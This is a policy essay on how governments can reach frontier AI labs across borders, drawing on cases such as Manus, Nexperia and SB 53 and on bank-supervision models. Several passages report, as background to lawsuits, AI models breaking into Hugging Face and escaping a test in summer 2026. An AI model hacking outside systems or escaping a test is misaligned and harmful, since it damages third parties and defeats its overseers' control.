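Most frontier labs differ from that Texas company because they choose to sell to millions of Europeans and can afford the lawyers. But the objection about democracy still applies to them when a European rule covers how they train a model or protect its weights, since changes to either are hard to confine to Europe.

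Supporters of the rules reply that data and AI outputs cross borders, so a country can't protect its public by regulating only local companies. A home state that blocks foreign enforcement may not provide protection of its own. The United States, for example, has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they affected customers in the EU. If the United States stopped the EU from acting, those customers would have to rely on American officials, whom they can't vote for, to oversee OpenAI.

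The Apple case complicates this argument, because American pressure apparently protected people in many countries from a British order. A home government seems most justified in shielding a company when a foreign order affects people outside the country that issued it and the company can't confine the change to that country. Shielding the company is much harder to justify when a regulator asks only for protections for its own residents. This reasoning would support the American objection to Britain's first notice, but not tariffs over a European fine for conduct in Europe.

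Companies can also challenge European overreach without a trade dispute. Mayer Brown suggests that a company could ask a national authority to exempt it from an EU law, appeal if refused, and have the national judge refer the question of the law's validity to the Court of Justice. This would be slow, but a court could narrow the law without removing everyone else's protections.

### China's reversal of the Manus sale

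A company can move its parent company to another country and still need something its old home state controls. The company behind Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, began in China in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It became a Singapore company in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

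Chinese authorities began investigating Manus's sale to Meta soon after it was announced. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that they had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review. That spring, China cited national security and ordered the companies to undo the sale. Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* names the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, as the body that reportedly gave the order. Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

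By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase it out, while Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It told some users to back up their files by 23 August because it would delete data they had created since the sale. It attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming them.

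China thus reversed a sale between a Californian buyer and a Singaporean company. Neither company has explained why it gave in, but both had reasons to. If the travel ban was as reported, Manus's founders could not leave China without official permission. Meta's social networks are blocked in China, but it earned about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, which was 11% of its revenue and several times the price of Manus.

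A frontier lab would have a harder time than Manus escaping its home government's control. An American lab could register a new parent company in Singapore in weeks, but its engineers and data centres would still be in the United States. The US government could also try to use export controls to stop the lab from sending its model weights abroad.

### The struggle over Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, shows what can happen when two governments each control part of a group. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, which makes many of its chips in Europe but sends most of them to a factory in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing.

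In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on essential goods to give itself a veto over important decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia. It feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court then suspended Zhang and put almost all of the Nexperia shares held by its Chinese owner, Wingtech, under independent control. American rules may have influenced the timing. Wingtech was on the US Entity List, and a coming rule would extend the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to escape that rule. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

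China banned exports from the Dongguan factory, and the Chinese subsidiary told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to the subsidiary. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda cut production. China then eased its ban, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. But the Amsterdam court still barred Wingtech from controlling the company, and the Dutch and Chinese sides of the company remained in dispute.

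The dispute over Nexperia has since moved to the courts. In September 2026 a Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related Dutch equipment maker, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that in November Nexperia filed suit in the Netherlands against Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese subsidiary for an estimated $2 billion, and won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU.

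The Amsterdam court also ordered Wingtech that month to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order has no legal effect in China and that it would appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). But Wingtech's shares in Nexperia are a valuable asset in the Netherlands, so it can't ignore a Dutch penalty as easily as Clearview did.

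The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning to divide the company, while Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations.

Each government could disrupt the other's half of the business, but neither could run the whole company. The same could happen if a host state took control of a frontier lab's research subsidiary. The state might keep the offices and perhaps the staff, but the parent could block access to the weights within minutes. Nexperia's factories had stocks of chips to sell when the two sides stopped cooperating, but a research team that lost access to its models and computers would have to stop most of its work that day.

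### Federal challenges to California's law

Governments within one country can also disagree about who may regulate a lab. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a plan to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the plan out of the bill.

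Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. The White House argued that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. State officials replied that they had to act because Congress hadn't.

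An executive order binds federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. To stop California from enforcing SB 53, its law on frontier developers, the federal government needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. A court could block the law for one of three main reasons:

1. **It conflicts with a federal statute.** This argument is weak while Congress has no comparable law on frontier safety.
2. **It burdens trade between states too heavily.** In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork, although most of the affected farms were in other states.
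3. **It violates free speech by forcing companies to publish information.** In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they moderated content. SB 53 also requires publication, but a safety framework is closer to ordinary product information than a policy on political speech is.

Congress could end the argument by passing a law. A bipartisan House draft released in June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would probably cover SB 53, but Congress had not enacted such a ban by early December.

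California can therefore still enforce SB 53, although the law is largely untested. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August, after its models' break-ins, the company asked California to add rules to the law. That request makes OpenAI less likely to challenge SB 53, but the Justice Department still could.

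Attorney General Rob Bonta has also used older state powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI about the break-ins in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, even an authority in the lab's home state can struggle to get documents without going to court.

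California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, calling it a "public nuisance" and accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Such lawsuits can rest on general laws that apply to any business, so they might survive a federal ban on laws that target AI development. Under such a ban, California could no longer require labs to publish safety frameworks, but it could probably still sue a lab that published one voluntarily and misled the public about following it.

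## Securing reach in advance: local subsidiaries and shared supervision

The authorities that fined Clearview and 4chan began looking for something to seize only after the companies had refused to pay. A legislature can spare its regulators that search by deciding in advance what a foreign lab must keep in the country, or which foreign authority will supervise it on behalf of all the countries involved. Bank supervisors have about fifty years of experience with both approaches.

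### The US rule for large foreign banks

Until 2014 the US Federal Reserve left much of the supervision of foreign banks to their home countries, and relied on each parent to support its American business in a crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2014) explains why it stopped. In 1999 the US branches of foreign banks were net recipients of money from their parents, but in 2008 they sent a net total of more than $600 billion to affiliates abroad. The banks' US operations had come to depend on short-term borrowing, and American supervisors had trouble tracking how the banks used the money abroad. A parent in trouble in several countries at once might also have to choose which of its businesses to save.

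The new rule required a foreign bank with at least $50 billion of US assets outside its branches to put its US subsidiaries under a single US holding company by July 2016 (Federal Reserve, 2014). The holding company generally has to meet the same capital requirements as an American one, and it must pass stress tests that estimate whether it would survive a severe recession. The Federal Reserve can therefore deal with one company that has its own money in the United States.

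Banks objected that the Federal Reserve could instead ask their home supervisors for more information. They also wanted to keep managing their money centrally, so they could send it wherever it was needed. The Federal Reserve conceded that the rule could raise costs and reduce flexibility. But it replied that other governments don't design their standards to protect the American financial system, and that American banks abroad already faced similar local requirements. It raised the threshold from the $10 billion it had first proposed. It also let branches keep relying on their parents' capital, since a branch is legally part of the parent.

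The rule has given the Federal Reserve power over foreign parent companies. In 2018 it rejected the capital plan of Deutsche Bank's US holding company, which then needed permission to pay dividends to its parent in Frankfurt. Some foreign banks reduced what the rule covered by moving assets into branches or out of the United States. In 2019 the EU adopted a similar requirement for foreign banking groups with at least €40 billion of assets within the bloc. A government that requires foreign firms to set up a local company should therefore expect other governments to require the same of its own firms.

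### The EU's rule for critical technology suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) extends this approach from banks to the technology companies they depend on. Three EU financial authorities, the European Supervisory Authorities, can designate a supplier as "critical" if its failure would disrupt the financial system. They consider how many important banks and insurers rely on the supplier and how hard it would be to replace. They count services from the supplier's whole group and include indirect reliance, so a bank that uses an AI model through another company's cloud service can still count as depending on the lab.

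A supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. If it doesn't, the law prohibits EU banks and insurers from using it. These customers hold European licences and can't ignore their supervisors. According to the law's introduction, the subsidiary is mainly meant to make penalties enforceable, and the supplier may keep its data and servers abroad.

In November 2025 the authorities designated the first 19 suppliers. They started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025), so much of the information about who relied on which supplier already existed. The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Amazon's European cloud company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It also names some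 American companies directly, such as Bloomberg and IBM. Both had long had European subsidiaries, so the authorities have not yet applied the 12-month deadline to a supplier that is unwilling to set one up.

Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were also likely to come under the law, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) links this to banks' growing dependence on AI.

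An authorised representative mostly passes on papers, but a DORA subsidiary is supposed to do more. The European Supervisory Authorities' *DORA guide on oversight activities* (2025) expects it to have:

- the authority and technical means to get information from the rest of the group
- managers senior enough to commit the supplier
- enough knowledgeable staff to deal with inspectors
- offices where inspectors can work
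- access to money for supervision fees and penalties, if necessary from other companies in the group

These are expectations rather than duties, because the guide isn't legally binding (European Supervisory Authorities, *ESAs publish guide on DORA Oversight activities*, 2025). The guide also sets no minimum capital. If the parent refused to send money for a penalty, the authorities might be able to collect no more from the subsidiary than from an ordinary sales company.

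The penalties are fairly small. The authorities can charge a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, for at most six months. For a supplier with a turnover of €40 billion, that is about €1.1 million a day and €200 million in total, a sixth of the maximum fine for the same company under the EU AI Act. There is no penalty for ignoring the authorities' security recommendations, but they can name the supplier publicly. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to suspend or end their use of the service, which would be a more serious threat to a lab with many banking customers.

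Inspections outside the EU are much weaker. Article 36, the European Union's *Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer outside the Union* (2022), allows them only if:

1. the authority can't do its job properly without one
2. the inspection directly concerns services to EU financial firms
3. the supplier consents
4. the foreign government's relevant authority has been notified and does not object

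Even then, the inspectors may enter the premises, copy records and interview people who agree to talk, but they can't summon the supplier's staff or seal the building as they could in Dublin. If the supplier or the foreign authority refuses, the inspectors must work from the documents they have. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

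### What a lab's local company could and could not do

A legislature could require every frontier lab that sells in its country to set up a similar company there. The benefit to the regulator would depend on what that company had to hold.

| Task | Ordinary sales company | Company with a deposit and access to the group's records | Company that also has the weights and engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
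| Stop selling the model locally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Produce safety test results | Mostly those it uses in sales | Yes, until the parent cuts its access | Yes |
| Pay a large fine | Only from what it happens to hold | Up to the size of the deposit | Up to the size of the deposit |
| Change the model | No | No | Yes |
| Run the model against the parent's wishes | No | No | Perhaps, if it has enough chips |

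A legislature can probably expect no more than the arrangement in the middle column, because few labs would put their best engineers and weights in a country just to satisfy its regulator. That arrangement would have solved the Italian and Greek authorities' problem with Clearview, but it would not have helped Europeans who lost Fable 5 in June 2026, because the parent would still have controlled the model.

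Holding a deposit costs a lab money, and a large market can impose that cost more easily than a small one. The lab in the exit calculation has worldwide revenue of €40 billion. If its local company had to hold €1.2 billion, enough for the maximum fine under the AI Act, and the lab could have earned five percentage points more on that money elsewhere, the deposit would cost it €60 million a year. That is a minor expense in a market where the lab makes a profit of €3.2 billion, but three-quarters of its profit in one where it makes €80 million. The smaller country would do better to require a deposit of a tenth of local revenue, or €20 million, which would cost the lab about €1 million a year.

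Trade agreements can also limit a country's ability to require local subsidiaries. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, generally bars each country from requiring the others' service companies to open a local office before selling there, though it has exceptions.

A more serious objection is that local staff can become hostages. In 2021 Russia passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open offices there. That September, Apple and Google removed an opposition voting app from their Russian stores after officials reportedly threatened to prosecute their employees. X closed its Brazilian office in 2024 over a similar threat, though that one came from a court in a democracy. A deposit avoids some of this danger because a government can seize money without arresting anybody. Legislators worried about how other countries might copy their law should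 probably prefer deposits and access to records over rules that require named executives to live in the country.

### Home and host supervisors in banking

Governments can also divide the work, so that each supervises the part of a group it can reach. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, first set out such a division in the Basel Concordat of 1975, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. The Committee agreed that no foreign bank should escape supervision and that home and host authorities shared the responsibility. It revised the Concordat in 1983, after Italian and Luxembourg authorities disagreed over who was responsible for a Luxembourg subsidiary of the failed Banco Ambrosiano. Under the new version, home supervisors were to look at the whole group's business worldwide.

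The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed how a group could defeat this arrangement. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, where the law did not treat it as a bank. It owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran both largely from London. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors. Luxembourg was nominally the home of much of the group but saw very little of its business, while the Bank of England treated the London operation as mainly Luxembourg's responsibility. Losses and false loans could move between the two banks without any supervisor seeing both sides of the transfer.

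In the late 1980s, supervisors from several countries formed a "college" to share what they knew about BCCI. The college formed late, and none of its members had both the information and the authority to supervise the whole group. Regulators closed the bank in July 1991, after an audit report commissioned by the Bank of England described fraud on a huge scale. Estimates of the losses reached around $10 billion.

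The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with four minimum standards:

1. A capable home authority should supervise every international bank as a whole group.
2. A bank should need permission from both its home and host authorities before it opens abroad.
3. The home authority should be able to get information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. A host authority that finds any of these missing may restrict the bank or keep it out.

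The fourth standard gave host states a way to enforce the other three. A 1991 US law already required foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval for new US offices, which depended partly on how well their home countries supervised them. In 1995 the EU required banks to have their head office in the same member state as their registered office, which would have ruled out BCCI's structure.

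Supervisory colleges became common after the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 governments asked for one for each major international bank. The home supervisor usually chairs the meetings, and members exchange information under confidentiality agreements and try to agree on the bank's main risks. Colleges work less well when governments have to decide who bears a loss. The supervisors of Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank, had been cooperating for years when it ran out of money in 2008. Governments rescued it jointly, but within days the Dutch government bought the Dutch parts.

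A supervisory college for a frontier lab could begin by pooling information that its members already get separately. The AI Office can demand documents, the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement, California receives incident reports, and the FTC has subpoenaed internal records, but none of them has all of this information. Laws against disclosing confidential business information might prevent them from sharing it, and the college would need a chair. The United States has no federal authority that supervises frontier labs as whole groups, so the college would lack its most important member.

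The members would also need to agree on which models to discuss. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that two laws with the same computing threshold can cover different models if they count the computing power used in training differently. For example, one law might include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or used in a failed training run that the lab had to restart, while the other excludes it. A college for a named lab could avoid much of this problem by covering the company and everything it develops.

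### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banking supervisors can insist on local capital because a bank generally needs a licence to take deposits in the country or use the central bank's payment system. BNP Paribas had similar reasons to protect its New York licence. But a lab can serve a chatbot from Virginia to users in another country without needing permission.

Banks and AI labs also fail in different ways. Money held in the United States can repay an American depositor even if the parent bank in Europe collapses. If a lab's weights are stolen in Oregon, or a model helps someone build a weapon, money held in Dublin can compensate a few victims at most. The useful safeguard is where engineers train and guard the model, so the home supervisor matters more for labs than for banks, and the host state's subsidiary matters less.

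The comparison holds better for how supervisors study a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law often regulates whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They think AI supervisors should likewise examine a developer's procedures, including how it protects secret algorithms and watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. Bank examiners do this sort of work by returning to the same firm year after year, and they have the money to do it. Fees on the suppliers fund DORA's supervision, and its examination teams borrow specialists from national authorities. Both arrangements would suit the AI Office, which is short of staff.

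DORA also suggests a substitute for the missing licence. Most labs don't need a licence, but many of their best customers do, including banks, insurers, hospitals and phone companies. A government can forbid those customers to buy from a lab that refuses supervision. However, the EU's legislators wrote into DORA that its approach should not become a model for supervising other financial activities. Such a ban would also not cover ordinary chatbot users, and a regulator could justify it more easily for risks to the customers' own services than for the theft of weights or a dangerous experiment inside the lab.

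### Relying on another country's assurance

A country with little leverage could accept safety checks done elsewhere and keep the power to act if those checks fail. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) recommend this for Britain in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, based on a meeting of experts at Oxford. British authorities would rely on "credible assurances" from foreign regulators where they could, but could act directly to prevent harm in an emergency. The law would cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK.

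That wording would solve the problem the Serious Fraud Office had with KBR, because Parliament would have said plainly that the law applies to companies abroad. It would also avoid the EU's difficulty with the summer 2026 incidents, since a model that breaks out of a test can have harmful effects without being on the market. But the word "foreseeable" would cause disputes. OpenAI could argue that nobody foresaw its models attacking Hugging Face in July, though that would be harder to argue about a second escape.

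Caputo and colleagues also want Britain to offer free evaluations and safety certificates to developers of open-weight models, who might otherwise have little reason to take part. They hope a well-designed British law would influence foreign labs by example, a "London effect". This seems optimistic for a market of Britain's size unless the law's requirements are much the same as the EU's.

The British government promised in 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but in 2025 it postponed the bill in favour of a broader one. Britain still had no frontier AI statute in early December 2026.

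The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a foreign regulator and the value of an emergency power. Other countries largely accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the aircraft, and the agency had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In March 2019 China, Britain and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did. European officials later carried out their own review and let it fly again about two months after the United States. These groundings worked because an aircraft has to enter a country to serve it. A British order against a dangerous AI model could cut off users in Britain and bind the lab's staff in London, but the model would keep running in California.

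Britain would also have to decide whose assurance to accept. The AI Office could provide assurance for models on the EU market once it has evaluated a few. California requires labs to publish their safety frameworks but doesn't certify that their models are safe, and the US Commerce Department's testing centre works with labs by agreement.

These bodies meet in an international network of government AI institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore. The members can share test methods, compare results and run joint exercises. An early exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, so nobody needed a lab's permission. The American and British institutes have also tested some closed models together before release, but they relied on the lab's cooperation. The network cannot compel a lab to provide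 a model, and a member that learned something in confidence may not be free to tell the others. In December 2025 the network took a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety, which is a fairly accurate description of what it can offer a regulator.

### The three proposals in Congress

For most frontier labs, the US government is best placed to supervise the whole corporate group. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals to give it that job, which the newsletter Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

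| Proposal | Main difference | What foreign regulators might gain |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | An American counterpart, but no federal standard to rely on |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model is released | Protection from models that fail, with no vote on those that pass |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside labs, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | A better-informed counterpart, and perhaps a way for foreign victims to sue |

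The last column is inference, because all the powers would belong to American officials. The MONITOR Act would probably protect people abroad the most, since a model the government held back in California would not reach Toronto or Madrid either. It could also provide the credible assurance that the Oxford proposal needs. Under the SAFE AI Act, a European company harmed by an escaped model might be able to claim damages in an American court, depending on how the final text defines victims. Most of that draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

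Foreign governments would be trusting the Commerce Department, which has other interests. It promotes American industry, and its Secretary cut off every foreign user's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American regulator might approve a model whose main risks fell on other countries, or refuse to tell those countries what its evaluators had found.

Congress could reduce that problem by authorizing an American agency to gather evidence for foreign regulators, as it has done before. Since 1988, American law has allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to do this for foreign securities regulators, even when the conduct would not break American law. In 2006 Congress gave the FTC a narrower power to help foreign authorities investigate fraud and deception. A similar clause in an AI statute would let the AI Office or a British regulator ask the Commerce Department for test records that the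 foreign regulator couldn't get directly from the lab.

When a foreign authority asks the Securities and Exchange Commission for help, the Commission has to consider whether that authority would help it in return. Under a similar rule for AI, Britain could offer access to DeepMind's researchers in London, and Ireland could offer access to the companies that sign most of the labs' European contracts. A country where the labs have only customers would have much less to offer.
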